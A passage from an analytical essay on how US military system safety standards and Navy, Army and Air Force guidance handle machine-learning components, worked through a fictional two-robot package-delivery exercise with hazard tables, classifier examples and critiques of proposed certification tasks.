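The first two tests differ only in the distance, the first and third only in whether the truck is moving, and the second and fourth only in the button. If the programmer had typed "or" where the rule has "and", the truck would brake in the second test with nothing in front of it, and the tester would notice. If the tests written from the requirements don't exercise a condition, either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement called for.

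A network that replaces the rule commonly computes many thousands of weighted sums and sets each negative one to zero. Apart from counting repetitions, the only decision in the code is whether a sum is negative. A single photograph produces both negative and non-negative sums, so it is likely to exercise every line and every decision, giving full coverage. The same would be true if the weights were random numbers and the network could not distinguish a person from a hedge.

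Testers could be stricter and treat each unit in the network as a separate decision, looking for pictures that push its sum above and below zero. They would need more pictures and would probably find some errors. But unlike the conditions in the written rule, a unit usually doesn't correspond to any part of the requirement, such as the 10 metres, so testing every unit this way would not show that the truck brakes for people.

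Another of the guide's tasks, at levels 1 and 2, is to keep the most critical functions in separate parts of the design so that the programme can concentrate its effort on them. A network's weights serve many purposes at once, so the engineers can't isolate the part that recognises people and must assign the highest level to the whole network.

The programme manager must then decide whether to call the code analysis complete. If the engineers review only the code around the network, calling the task complete satisfies the paperwork, but nobody has examined the part that decides whether to brake. Calling it incomplete is more honest, but the programme must then record a high risk that more money won't remove, because nobody knows how to do the missing work. Every network with this much control over something lethal would then carry a high risk by default, however well it did in tests.

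### How the services have responded

The Air Force, which maintains the standard, drafted a revision F in January 2021. Green (2023) quotes the covering letter in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a conference talk in which he gave his own views. The letter calls the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and explains that software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, an assumption that no longer held. The draft defined some AI safety tasks for contractors, but its planned criticality matrix and criticality index for AI were unfinished. It therefore lacked the most important part, the index, which determines how much work a programme must do.

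The letter's diagnosis is a little off. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so testers can repeat a test and get the same result. But they can't work out from the requirement how the network will respond to a new picture. Software that keeps learning in service is a harder case, because earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

In February 2021 the Pentagon's standards officials decided to set up a joint working group on the whole standard. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it in favour of a civil one, or something in between. By October 2024, according to the group's briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, its technical experts had listed 62 gaps and ranked them by priority. The briefing gives only the total for all subjects in the standard, so it doesn't show how much needs fixing for AI. If the group recommended keeping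 the standard and its superiors agreed, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then decide what to put in a revision G.

The standard's only amendment so far came in September 2023 and concerned harm to civilians. In June 2026 a commercial catalogue still listed that amended edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current. Revision F had therefore apparently not come out, more than five years after the first draft.

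Parts of the services have meanwhile issued their own guidance. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) is a two-page advisory for offices that buy or modify aircraft. It warns that the usual software tests and analyses may not be enough for learning software, which typically does not meet all of the service's existing airworthiness criteria for software. It says programmes may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and advises them to talk to the airworthiness engineers early. This advice is sensible, but the advisory contains no substitute tests, so each programme has to negotiate its own.

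Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes an update to the software safety regulation of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The update adapts the process for AI, including how analysts determine control authority and the level of rigor. Mutuel's office expects systems to range from aids for a human operator to AI that makes decisions a human can override. It wants to assess the risks of the equipment together with the risks of how soldiers use it, and to have the units that receive the equipment monitor it afterwards.

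Mutuel also lists stages of a network's development that a safety analyst should examine. One is pruning, in which engineers delete weights to make a network smaller and faster. A pruned network might keep its average score but lose the ability to recognise something rare, such as a person lying in the road, so she wants safety constraints on what engineers may remove. The 2018 guide's questions for code reviewers would not lead anyone to check for this loss. She thinks existing hazard analyses may be ill suited to the uncertainty about how forces will use some AI systems. The command plans to add a method called system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe commands as well as failed parts, but she does not regard it as a complete solution.

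*System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (Devoid and Middendorf, 2024) proposes a separate safety process for AI, the one used at A-P-T Research, an engineering contractor in Alabama. Devoid and Middendorf argue that a programme cannot leave AI to its software safety staff, partly because software engineers may not know how to judge training data. After setting a level of rigor, the firm's analysts carry out four analyses: how the AI component's output affects the rest of the system, the conditions in which the component will operate, the origin and quality of its data, and the model itself. For the truck, analysts might find in the second analysis that the unit will drive at night while all the training pictures show daylight.

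The remedies are better data and "guardrails", which are usually ordinary programs that block any output outside set limits. A guardrail helps most when someone can state the limit in advance. For example, it can stop the truck from exceeding 20 km/h whatever speed the network outputs, but it can't easily correct the network for missing a person on the road unless another sensor detects them.

Devoid and Middendorf make a good case that someone with the right training has to examine the data, though they report no trial comparing their process with ordinary software safety work. It is less clear that the process has to be separate, because the hazards their analysts find go back into the programme's existing records and the standard's broad definition of software already includes data. A revised standard could add data analysis to the tasks for each index and keep the rest of the grading.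 Devoid and Middendorf also warn against relying too heavily on a measured success rate, because a slight change in operating conditions can alter it considerably. The same warning would apply to any new AI index that let a programme submit a test score in place of the missing code analysis.

*Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out the Navy's proposal, which keeps the idea of a level of rigor but changes the tasks. The proposal has fourteen tasks for AI, spread over five stages of development.

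## The Navy's two-robot exercise: from the scenario to the critical functions

A year before the fourteen tasks, the Navy tried a safety analysis on an invented system with many learned components. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which certifies Navy weapons as safe, funded the work. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who wrote it up with their colleague Loren Edwards, began by listing everyone with a stake in the result. Safety engineers knew that AI in a weapon was safety-significant but had no agreed set of tasks for examining it. The service members who would use the weapon assumed it was safe. Programme managers were under pressure to deliver and accepted the risk. NOSSA had many questions, including what it could mean to analyse a network's architecture, design or code when even its developer only partly understands how it works.

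The team decided that existing methods could not answer these questions and that it needed a system on which to develop new methods. It used a fictional programme so that it could combine many kinds of machine learning in one design and trace each from the mission to the code. To make the programme realistic, it adapted research already under way at several naval commands.

When the paper appeared in May 2021, the team had finished its design analysis of all the learned functions but was still implementing them. The exercise is therefore evidence about whether an analyst can fill in the forms for a learned component. It did not measure how often the robots would deliver to the wrong person, or whether the analysis would reduce those errors.

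### The delivery

Two identical pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way. The robots then walk the rest, by different routes if necessary, and hand their packages to a single recipient at the same moment. A computer program called the mission planner chooses the robots and routes beforehand. It may be raining, and the streets are full of cars, other robots and pedestrians, some of whom look much like the recipient from the side. Because the packages are hazardous and valuable, the team classed delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap.

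This operational view is looser than the framework's activity diagrams because it names the equipment. It also reads as though the robots stand in for weapons rather than parcel carriers. The team calls the image-guided part of each robot a "seeker", the usual word for the part of a missile that finds the target, and has two dangerous loads reach one person at once. If so, some safeguards will not carry over, because a target won't help to prove who they are, as a parcel's recipient can.

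### Subsystems and interfaces

In the systems view, the team divided the planner and the robots into subsystems and gave each a method:

| Where | Method | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Simple statistical classifiers | Choose the stored summary of simulated missions that best fits this one |
| Planner | Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Estimate figures missing from the summary |
| Planner | Minimax search | Find the worst conditions on each leg of the route and the best response to them |
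| Planner | Non-linear optimisation | Pick the robots and routes |
| Robot | Deep neural network | Choose movements, such as slowing down and holding out the package |
| Robot | Convolutional neural network (a type suited to images) | Recognise the recipient and steer the last stretch |
| Robot | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Adjust speed and direction so that both robots arrive together |

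Minimax and optimisation are search methods that do not learn from data, but they use figures from the learned parts. A bad estimate from the random forest can therefore produce a bad route even if the optimiser works correctly.

The team also specified the interfaces: the messages between subsystems, the commands that read and write databases, and the programming interfaces through which one piece of software calls another. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a companion paper on a slightly different version of the scenario, lists databases of obstacles, weather and police intelligence among the planner's inputs. If a database command fetches yesterday's weather, the planner may send a robot towards an underpass that has flooded overnight, even though every algorithm has worked as designed.

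### Four ways to reach the wrong person

The team named navigation, sensor data, image recognition and timing as safety-significant functions. An analyst can derive them by asking how a stranger could end up with a package.

The robot might go to the wrong place. For most of the walk, it follows GPS waypoints and uses conventional software to avoid obstacles. At a set distance from the recipient, a separate switching function hands control to the convolutional network. If the switch comes too early, the network starts searching for the recipient on the wrong street. A thief might also take the package on the way. Engineers would normally call theft a security problem, but the team counted it as a safety problem so that it could study how the network steers around people.

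The robot might also work from bad pictures, such as an old image left in its database. Each robot stores its own images and shares none with the other, so neither can correct the other. Even with good pictures, the network might mistake a stranger for the recipient. The developers had some real photographs of recipients in profile, but most of the training images were synthetic, including the buildings, rain and night lighting behind the figures.

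Timing is the least obvious of the four. The recipient leaves after getting one package, without waiting for the other, so a robot that arrives late may find only strangers.

### Following a late robot down through the design

At the operational level, the recipient must get both packages together. At the systems level, each robot needs the other's expected arrival time, so the two must exchange messages regularly. They must also arrive within a set time of each other, such as ten seconds.

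Suppose both robots have 1,200 metres left and walk at 1.5 metres a second, so that they would arrive in 800 seconds. One reaches the flooded underpass and has to walk an extra 300 metres. To arrive on time, it would need to average almost 1.9 metres a second. If its top speed is 1.7, it will be 82 seconds late whatever the learned controller does. For the two to arrive together, the other robot must slow to about 1.4 metres a second. The requirement on the controller therefore has to apply to the two robots jointly, and its training has to include cases in which the robot that is on schedule slows down for the late one.

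A late arrival causes the mishap only if the image network then identifies a stranger as the recipient, so the timing hazard also creates a requirement that the network be able to detect when the recipient is absent. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, explain that a classifier with a fixed set of categories must fail on anything outside them, unless one category means "none of the above" and the method gives it special support.

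Testers could easily miss that the network is more likely to pick a stranger when a robot is late. Suppose the robots arrive too far apart on one mission in 50, and the network picks a stranger in one delivery in 500 when the recipient is present. Multiplying the two gives one mishap from lateness in 25,000 missions. But by the time a late robot arrives, the recipient has gone, and if the network then picks a stranger one time in 20, the true rate is one in 1,000. Analysing the functions separately, each with its own test score, would understate the rate by a factor of 25.

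### What changes in the functional hazard analysis

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in how ordinary functional hazard analysis determines a function's safety significance. Analysts assign severity and control category as they do for other software. If nothing checks the image network, it gets a criticality index of 1, and the programme must do a code analysis that nobody knows how to do.

The team added three columns to the form for the steps after that grading. In one, the analyst records whether the function is an "AI Type", based on a two-point score. A function gets a point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, rather than from an equation that accurately describes the physics. It also gets a point if they built it from only a sample of the cases it will have to process. A function with at least one point is an AI Type. The image network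 scores two, because its training pictures are largely synthetic and no collection of pictures includes every street and passer-by.

The paper offers a question for each criterion. The first is whether another developer could produce different statistics under the same conditions, and the second is whether the training set is the whole population. If the developers of a regression line had every point that would ever occur, they could store the points and would not need the line.

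A score like this avoids arguments about what counts as AI, and it catches hand-built simulation models as well as neural networks. But it also catches many other things, such as a table of braking distances measured in 200 test stops, because the table comes from a sample and another engineer's 200 stops would give slightly different figures. The score doesn't distinguish that table from a network with millions of weights, and the procedure treats a score of one the same as a score of two. The team presents the score as a prompt for a conversation between the safety analyst and the developer, and it works for that purpose, but it gives little indication of how hard a function will be to analyse.

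The other two columns ask the programme to justify its choices. It has to explain why conventional code won't do, for example by considering whether the cases could be split into smaller groups that a programmer could handle with rules. If the developers want a deep network, they must say whether they have enough data for it and whether they considered an older, simpler method. Then they have to explain why the function needs to act without a person or conventional technology checking it. For the image network, a completed row might contain the following:

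| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function and failure | Recognise the recipient; accepts a stranger |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Control category and index | Category 1, index 1 |
| AI Type (new) | Score 2; convolutional network trained on synthetic and some real images |
| Why learning? (new) | Nobody can write rules for a person's profile in rain, at dusk and partly hidden |
| Why autonomous? (new) | Not justified: the robot can stop and wait for an operator to confirm the match |

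The last entry would lead the designers to go back and add a check. The column is meant to prompt such changes, and it is probably the most useful part of the revised form, because the programme has to justify autonomy that it may have adopted out of habit.

A weakness of this column is that, under the team's recommendation, only a programme whose design can't include a check must document the function's expected success rate, where its training data came from, whether the data are sufficient, and whether outsiders will review them. The later subsystem analysis covers training data whether or not there is a check, but at this stage a programme can avoid some of these questions by adding an operator. The form doesn't require evidence that the operator catches mistakes.

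### Finding a place for a person

Nagy and Miller used interdependence analysis, a method from research on teams of people and robots, to work out where a person could help. The analyst breaks the mission into tasks, and each task into the capacities it needs. For each capacity, the analyst names the component that performs it and the person who could support it, and grades their ability by colour, from green for capable to red for no capacity. The analyst then asks whether the person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it to do something else.

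The table for the delivery robots has fifteen rows. Most of the answers depend on the operator's screen, which has seven functions relevant to safety. The operator can:

- take manual control of the robot
- see who is due to receive the package, and change it
- cancel the delivery
- check the recipient by eye
- abort the operation
- change the probability of success that the system requires before it acts
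- switch from a learned method to a conventional one.

In the row for recognising the recipient, the operator visually checks the person the robot has picked out. Nagy and Miller note that other systems may not allow such a check, and the risk may then have to be accepted.

The method is good at exposing opaque functions, and Nagy and Miller suggest that NOSSA require it of every programme seeking certification. They don't think it solves the problem of evaluating learned components, and their table has a gap. The main paper describes the timing function as a learned controller that changes the robots' speed, but the table's row on simultaneous delivery describes only a time check using GPS and a satellite radio, and no other row covers the controller. The navigation rows do let the operator take over a robot's speed and direction on the way. But nothing in the table prompts an analyst to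 ask how the learned controller might fail, or whether the operator would notice in time to take over.

The screen also creates hazards. An operator changing the recipient can enter the wrong one, and an operator in a hurry can lower the required probability until the robot delivers. Nagy and Miller accept that people may introduce errors, but respond that the Navy trains its people rigorously. However, training is among the least preferred ways to reduce risk under the military standard.

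### What a lower control category is worth

The main advice from the exercise is to lower every function that could cause a catastrophe to control category 3, where a person or another system must complete the software's command. The index then becomes 2, and the programme no longer has to analyse the code. Miller and Nagy state the motive directly in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, the slides for the companion paper: "avoiding code review requires lessening the autonomy of the AI enabled function".

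This approach is defensible because engineers who can't analyse the network can at least surround it with things they can analyse. The slides for the main paper, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), compare a learned component with a person, who also needs the right training and will also succeed only most of the time. When an organisation trusts an employee with something dangerous, it puts a second person or a lock in the way rather than examining the employee's brain.

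Whether this lowers the risk depends on the check. Suppose the image network picks a stranger once in 1,000 deliveries, and consider three designs:

| Check before the robot lets go | Share of wrong matches it stops | Wrong deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Operator compares a sharp live picture with a photograph of the recipient, with no time limit | 90 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Operator sees the robot's own dusk picture, marked "97 per cent match", and has three seconds | 10 per cent | 9 in 10,000 |
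| Recipient must enter a secret code | 99.99 per cent | 1 in 10 million |

The percentages are invented. All three designs have something between the network and the mishap, so an assessor who asked only whether a person or device completes the command would put all three in category 3 and exempt them from code analysis. In the second design, the programme would no longer have to examine the code, even though it had removed only a tenth of the risk.

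The standard is stricter, since category 3 also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. An operator looking through the robot's camera is not independent of it, because the dusk that causes the network's errors also obscures the stranger's face. On a strict reading, the second design stays in category 2, with an index of 1. The first design may stay there too if its live picture comes from the same camera. Nagy and Miller are less strict. They write that a function modified to include human involvement needs no code check, but elsewhere in the same paper they concede that approval is "meaningless" if the user doesn't know enough to judge how well the algorithm is performing.

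Kroll and Berzins give reasons to expect the second design to be common. People who supervise automation misread its state, come to depend on it, tire of watching it, and lose the skills they would need to take over. In studies they cite, people rated advice from machines as worse than advice from humans, regardless of its quality, but followed it more often. Better automation can make the problem worse. With one wrong match in 1,000, an operator who approves ten deliveries a day will see a mistake about every three months. If the developers cut the rate to one in 100,000, the operator will probably never see a mistake in their career, and will have little reason to check each picture carefully.

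A project that Nagy sponsored for the Navy, summarised in *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021), produced further evidence against relying on a person. The researchers unexpectedly found that a major cause of accidents with autopilots in aircraft and cars was that the automation met something it couldn't handle and passed control to a person who didn't know what was going on. They recommended that supervisors practise emergency recovery while the autopilot is running normally, and that designers add early warnings of unusual conditions so that people can start paying attention before the handover.

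The handover is fairly easy to fix for the delivery robots because they can stand still and wait, which a weapon in flight can't do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the American campaign group ARI, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, on the grounds that an operator with less time can end up approving whatever the system recommends. It would exempt defensive systems that have to act quickly. The exemption is understandable, but it would probably cover a battery like the one that shot down ZG710. Its crew may have had less than ten seconds. More importantly, they had only the computer's label to go on, and extra time helps only if operators have other information to check.

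Kroll and Berzins suggest asking whether the person will notice that the system has gone wrong, and whether they can understand it and stop the effect before it happens. These are better questions than whether a human is in the loop. A programme could answer them by experiment, for example by slipping 200 wrong matches into several weeks of routine approvals and counting how many the operators reject. If they reject 180, the programme has some evidence for the lower category, but if they reject only 20, having an operator does not justify relaxing the analysis of the network.

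The recipient's code is a much better check, and not only because of the number in the table. Dusk and lookalikes don't affect it, and engineers can read the few lines of software in the lock that compare the digits, so the programme can do the analysis there that it can't do on the network. This is the strongest argument for the exercise's advice, because the duty to analyse code moves to a component where someone can carry it out. However, this check disappears if the robots represent weapons.

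Even where the lower category is justified, an index of 2 still requires analysis of the architecture and design. NOSSA's question about what such analysis means for a neural network remains open.

### Requirements for what the robots must not do

Some checks need neither an operator nor the recipient. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Fasano and Silva (2026) look at unmanned submarines, which may be out of contact for long periods. Since no operator can step in, they want programmes to write "negative requirements", which state what the vehicle must never do, such as enter a restricted area or carry on after its sensors have degraded. Each requirement traces to a specific hazard, legal limit or ethical concern.

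A separate piece of software, which Fasano and Silva call a sidecar, enforces these rules on the learned part. They would ideally have a different contractor build it, so that the people rewarded for performance don't also control the limits. Developers can retrain the learned part as often as they like, but each time they must test again that the forbidden behaviour does not occur, including in simulations with failed sensors and hostile interference.

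A negative requirement would work well for the late robot, such as "A robot shall not release its package unless, within the last second, the other robot has reported that it is also in position." A programmer can implement this with a position reading, a message and a clock. If the radio fails, both robots keep their packages, so the fault prevents the delivery rather than causing a death. An error in the learned speed controller can then no longer cause the mishap by itself, so its index could justifiably fall. Some danger remains because the recipient may get tired of waiting and leave while both robots are among strangers.

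The most important rule, "A robot shall not give its package to anyone but the recipient", is easy to write and to trace to the mishap, but the sidecar can enforce it only if it can identify the recipient. Without a code or some other token, it would need its own recogniser, probably another network trained on similar pictures and liable to similar mistakes. This is a common weakness of guardrails. Fasano and Silva argue that assessors can concentrate on whether the limits hold and leave aside the inner workings of the AI. Their argument is convincing only for limits that conventional software can measure.

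Their proposal is also untested. They worked from published reports and an imagined submarine programme, and left trials on real programmes to future research. A trial would need to record how many of a programme's worst hazards a rule over measurable quantities can block, and how many depend, as with the stranger at dusk, on the accuracy of a trained model.

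## The Navy's two-robot exercise: from the function to the classifier and its data

For the lower half of the analysis, Nagy and Sivapragasam turned from the robots' image network to a much simpler component, a Naïve Bayes classifier in the mission planner. The planner stores "meta-models", tables that summarise the results of many simulated missions. For each leg of the route, the classifier uses sensor readings and entries typed by people to pick the type of table that fits. Later parts of the planner use the figures in that table to choose robots and routes. If the classifier picks the wrong type of table, the planner may overestimate how fast a robot can walk part of the route, and the robot may arrive after the recipient has left.

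The classifier sorts its input into five classes using 17 attributes, the separate pieces of information it receives. In his 2022 follow-up, Nagy names the classes after the phases of the delivery: loading the robots onto trucks, driving to the drop-off point, unloading, walking to the recipient and handing over the packages. The team chose Naïve Bayes for the written example because a simple algorithm would not distract from the method of analysis. It simulated 15,000 training examples and used them to train two alternatives, logistic regression and a random forest.

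### How the classifier reaches a decision

A Naïve Bayes classifier starts with how common each class is and multiplies that by how often each observed attribute value occurs within the class:

P(class) × P(attribute 1 | class) × P(attribute 2 | class) × … × P(attribute 17 | class)

The factor P(attribute 1 | class) is the share of training examples of that class in which the first attribute had the value now observed. The classifier computes the product for each of the five classes and picks the class with the largest.

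Suppose a leg is either a walking leg or a handover leg, the two are equally common, and a position report puts the recipient within 50 metres. (The figures here are invented.) If the recipient is that close in 90 per cent of the handover examples and 10 per cent of the walking ones, the odds of a handover are nine to one, a probability of 90 per cent.

This multiplication is correct only if the attributes vary independently within each class. Suppose another attribute is the expected walking time to the recipient, which the planner calculates from the same position report. It adds no information, but the classifier multiplies by nine again, and the odds of a handover rise to 81 to one. Now suppose the position report is wrong, and an operator correctly enters that no handover is due on this leg, an entry 20 times as common in the walking examples as in the handover examples. If the classifier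 counted the position once, the odds would be 9 to 20 and it would choose a walk. Because it counts the position twice, the odds are 81 to 20 and it chooses a handover, with a reported confidence of 80 per cent.

Nagy and Sivapragasam want reviewers to ask whether the attributes are independent. In a military planner they often won't be, because many attributes come from the same few sources and one bad link can corrupt several together. In *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, Nagy (2021) gives the example of a smile, which moves both ends of the mouth, so a developer should not count them as two attributes. He wants attributes to be independent, or their correlation to be acceptably low, before anyone applies his measurements to a function that could kill people. He gives no correlations for the exercise's 17 attributes.

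The reviewers' list also includes the size of "alpha", a small number that developers add to every count. It determines how the classifier treats events that the simulation left out. If the 15,000 examples divide equally, there are 3,000 for each class. If none of the 3,000 handover examples has a flooded street, then without alpha the factor for a flooded street is zero. This makes the whole product zero, and the classifier can never choose a handover on a flooded street, however strong the other evidence. With an alpha of one and an attribute that has two possible values, the factor becomes 1 in 3,002.

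A reviewer could read this whole classifier. If every attribute has two values, it consists of 85 shares and five class frequencies, all computed by counting training examples. A reviewer who doubts one of these numbers can look at the examples behind it, which isn't possible with the weights of the image network. The exercise therefore tried its lower steps on about the easiest kind of learned component to review. The network that decides who gets the package would be a much harder test.

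### Six questions about a corrupted message

In the slides for the exercise, Nagy and colleagues define a subsystem hazard analysis more narrowly than the military standard does, as a detailed analysis that determines the level of rigor. Their form has one table for describing the hazard, much like the one for conventional software, and another for the questions a developer has to answer. The only new column, "Focus", groups these questions by subject. The questions are specific to learned components, and the team worked out two subjects in detail, corrupted interfaces and the sources of the training data.

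The analyst goes through six questions for each message, database command or programming interface that feeds a learned function. Suppose the planner asks a weather database for the rainfall on each leg, and a damaged reply gives 900 millimetres an hour. A filter rejects the figure as impossible and passes on a blank, which is how the exercise's software treated readings outside their proper range. The analyst's answers might run as follows:

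1. *Would the corruption create variations that need extra training?* Yes, if every training example so far has a rainfall figure.
2. *Would the make-up of the training data have to change?* Yes. The examples need a substitute from another source, such as a report on the road surface.
3. *Will the developers consider these variations when they choose the algorithm?* They should. Naïve Bayes can leave the missing factor out of its product, but logistic regression needs some number in its place.
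4. *Will they need many more examples?* If the link loses the rainfall on one mission in 20, about 750 examples in 15,000 should lack it.
5. *Will those examples be hard to find or create?* A simulation can blank the field at will, but live records contain only the failures that have happened.
6. *Will the added examples represent the corruption properly?* Not if the developers blank the field at random. A radio link may well fail most often in storms, so most of the blanks should fall in heavy rain.

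The analyst can then write a checkable requirement: "Of the 15,000 training examples, at least 750 shall have no rainfall figure, at least 500 of those shall simulate heavy rain, and all 750 shall include a road-surface report." A reader can trace this requirement up through the damaged message, the wrong table and the late robot to the stranger holding the package.

All six questions concern the training data. None prompts the analyst to repair the interface, which would often be cheaper and safer. A checksum would let the planner detect a damaged message and request it again, and a time stamp would let it reject outdated weather data. The standard ranks removing a hazard above coping with it, so these repairs should come before any retraining.

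The list also gives little help with corrupted values that look normal. If 20 millimetres of rain arrives as 2, the filter lets it through, and the classifier receives a complete, plausible set of attributes with one wrong value. Training the classifier on blank values does not prepare it for this error. An analyst could raise the case under the first question, but would have to think of it unprompted.

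### Where the data come from, and what happens when they stop

Training examples have to resemble the data the function will receive in service, including any missing data. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore sort learned functions by their data sources. In some functions, several sources each supply one or a few attributes, as the sensors and human entries do for the planner. In others, one source supplies all the attributes, as the camera does for the image network. Some functions combine both, for instance by using a camera picture with a GPS position and a radio message.

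When the attributes come from several sources, developers can train the function to use the remaining sources if one fails. But mud on a camera spoils every attribute in the picture at once. Nagy suggests that the developer may then need a second algorithm, trained on combinations of main and backup features, for pictures on which the first can't reach its confidence threshold, though this won't help if the picture has no usable features. He considers the combined arrangement the hardest to reproduce in a training set.

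He also distinguishes two reasons for an empty input. Data are "missing" when collection fails, for example when a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots and the software discards the figure. Data are "sparse" when the equipment works but has nothing to report, as when a radar has no target in range. Developers usually record missing data as a blank and sparse data as a zero.

In the end, the exercise's software did not distinguish between a working sensor that detected nobody and a broken sensor. It gave the algorithm no value in either case, which discards information that matters for safety. If a working sensor detects nobody in a street, the street is probably empty, but a broken sensor provides no evidence either way.

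The team divided each class's attributes into primary ones, which the planner normally expects to have, and secondary ones, which it uses when primary ones are missing. The truck-loading class has five of each. Nagy counts 9,580 combinations of present and absent attributes across the five classes and concludes that developers must decide which combinations to train on most.

The count is too high, and evidently nobody recomputed the table. A class with 11 attributes has at most 2 to the power 11, or 2,048, such combinations, but his table gives 3,384 for the truck-driving class. His conclusion still holds, because the maximum for all five classes together is 7,168, so 15,000 examples would provide only about two per combination, even before considering the attributes' values.

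### Fourteen tasks and five levels of confidence

By 2022 the questions had grown into Nagy's fourteen tasks, spread over five stages of development:

| Task | Stages |
|---|---|
| 1. Score the function as an AI Type | Requirements |
| 2. Justify using a learned method | Requirements |
| 3. Justify the function's autonomy | Requirements |
| 4. Discuss good practice in development | Requirements, architecture, test |
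| 5. Compare required and actual attribute rankings | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 6. Compare the shares of primary and other attributes | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 7. Discuss how to generate or collect the data | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 8. Set test data aside | Requirements, test |
| 9. Fill in tables for missing and sparse data | Requirements, algorithm design, test |
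| 10. Count which classes the model mistakes for which | Algorithm design, test |
| 11. Plot correct detections against false alarms | Algorithm design, code, test |
| 12. Balance fitting the training data against coping with new data | Algorithm design |
| 13. Do the subsystem hazard analysis | Algorithm design, code, test |
| 14. Discuss the choice and tuning of the algorithm | Algorithm design, code, test |

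Nagy wants the first nine in an "AI Development Plan" that the contractor must deliver. This is practical, because such evidence may be hard for a programme office to get later if the contract did not require it. Tasks 4, 7 and 14 are lists of questions to discuss and have no pass mark.

In Task 8, which may be the most valuable of the fourteen, someone draws a random set of test examples before any developer sees the data. If live data are scarce, Nagy recommends considering reserving all of them for testing. This matters because simulated test data share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator never floods an underpass, neither the training set nor the test set will include a flooded one, and the classifier can score well on the test and still fail on the street. To protect the test set from tampering, Nagy suggests recording every access on a blockchain, though an ordinary access log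 would probably be enough.

The tables in task 9 come in two copies, one for what the programme requires and one for what the developers achieved. They cover four things for each class:

- how many sources and attributes of each rank the function will have
- what share of the training examples uses each rank
- what success rate the function should reach with each mix of ranks
- how many examples there are, so that no class greatly outnumbers another.

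The printed tables are templates, with letters in place of numbers. The table of success rates is the most informative because it records how the trained model performs. If, for example, the classifier is right 96 per cent of the time on primary attributes and 70 per cent when it has to rely on secondary ones, this shows which failures the programme can't tolerate.

Equal numbers of examples, however, can bias a Naïve Bayes classifier, because it estimates from them that all five phases are equally common. If real plans contain ten walking legs for every handover, its starting probabilities will be wrong unless the developers supply the real frequencies separately.

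How many of the tasks a programme does depends on the level of confidence it wants. Counting a task once for each stage in which it appears, the levels compare as follows:

| Level | Nagy's label | Stages with tasks | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly confident | All five | 32 |
| 2 | Most confident | All except code | 26 |
| 3 | Confident | Requirements, architecture, test | 18 |
| 4 | Somewhat confident | Requirements, test | 14 |
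| 5 | Minimally confident | Requirements | 4 |

Level 3 drops the entire subsystem hazard analysis, including the six questions about corrupted messages. Level 5 keeps only the first four tasks, and the slides list no testing for it.

Level 2 still includes all fourteen tasks, but the task count understates what is lost from level 1. Level 2 drops the code stage, in which developers compare the finished training set with the ranking and ratios that the programme specified. Without that stage, a programme would record which attributes matter most but never check whether the data reflect this. The tables for missing and sparse data would catch some of the discrepancies, since they remain in the design and test stages.

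If these levels correspond to the standard's criticality indices, as the numbering suggests, a programme that followed the exercise's main advice would lose both the direct check on its training data and the code analysis. That advice was to put a person or another system between a learned function and a catastrophe, so that the function's index drops to 2. Whether losing these checks is acceptable depends on how well the added person or system catches errors, which none of the fourteen tasks measures.

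### The Training Set Alignment Test

The comparison of rankings in task 5 is the exercise's main measure of data quality. Before anyone generates data, people who know the mission rank the attributes of each class by importance. Once the training set exists, the developers rank the same attributes by how often they occur in it. A weighted calculation then scores the agreement between the two rankings, either out of 10 or as a percentage. Nagy likens this calculation to the filters that pick a known signal out of noise. In 2021 he recommended rejecting anything below 50 per cent. In 2022 he thought it might be reasonable to expect more than 50 per cent, or even 75.

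Suppose the mission staff rank rainfall first for walking legs, because floods delay the robots. If only 400 of the 3,000 walking examples include rainfall while nearly all include the time of day, the ranking in the data conflicts with the staff's. The developers must then either explain the mismatch or produce more examples. This test is useful because teams can easily train on whatever data are simplest to get.

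The truck-loading class scored 8.3 out of 10 in the 2022 paper and 80 per cent in the 2021 paper. The examples came from a simulation designed to emphasise the attributes the team thought important, so a high score mostly confirms that the simulation followed its design. A comparison with records of real deliveries would be stronger evidence, but there are no such records because the programme is fictional.

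Task 6 produced a less favourable result. For each class, the developers work out what share of the attributes and what share of the training examples are primary, then plot the two on a grid with green, yellow and red zones. In green, the programme needs to show only its data, success rates and alignment test results. In yellow, it must also argue that the function can handle the unexpected, and in red it must explain who or what will supervise the algorithm when the unexpected happens. Two of the exercise's five classes landed in green, two in yellow and one in red. Demanding supervision for the red class is sensible, but each programme draws its own zones, so a team short of time could enlarge the green one.

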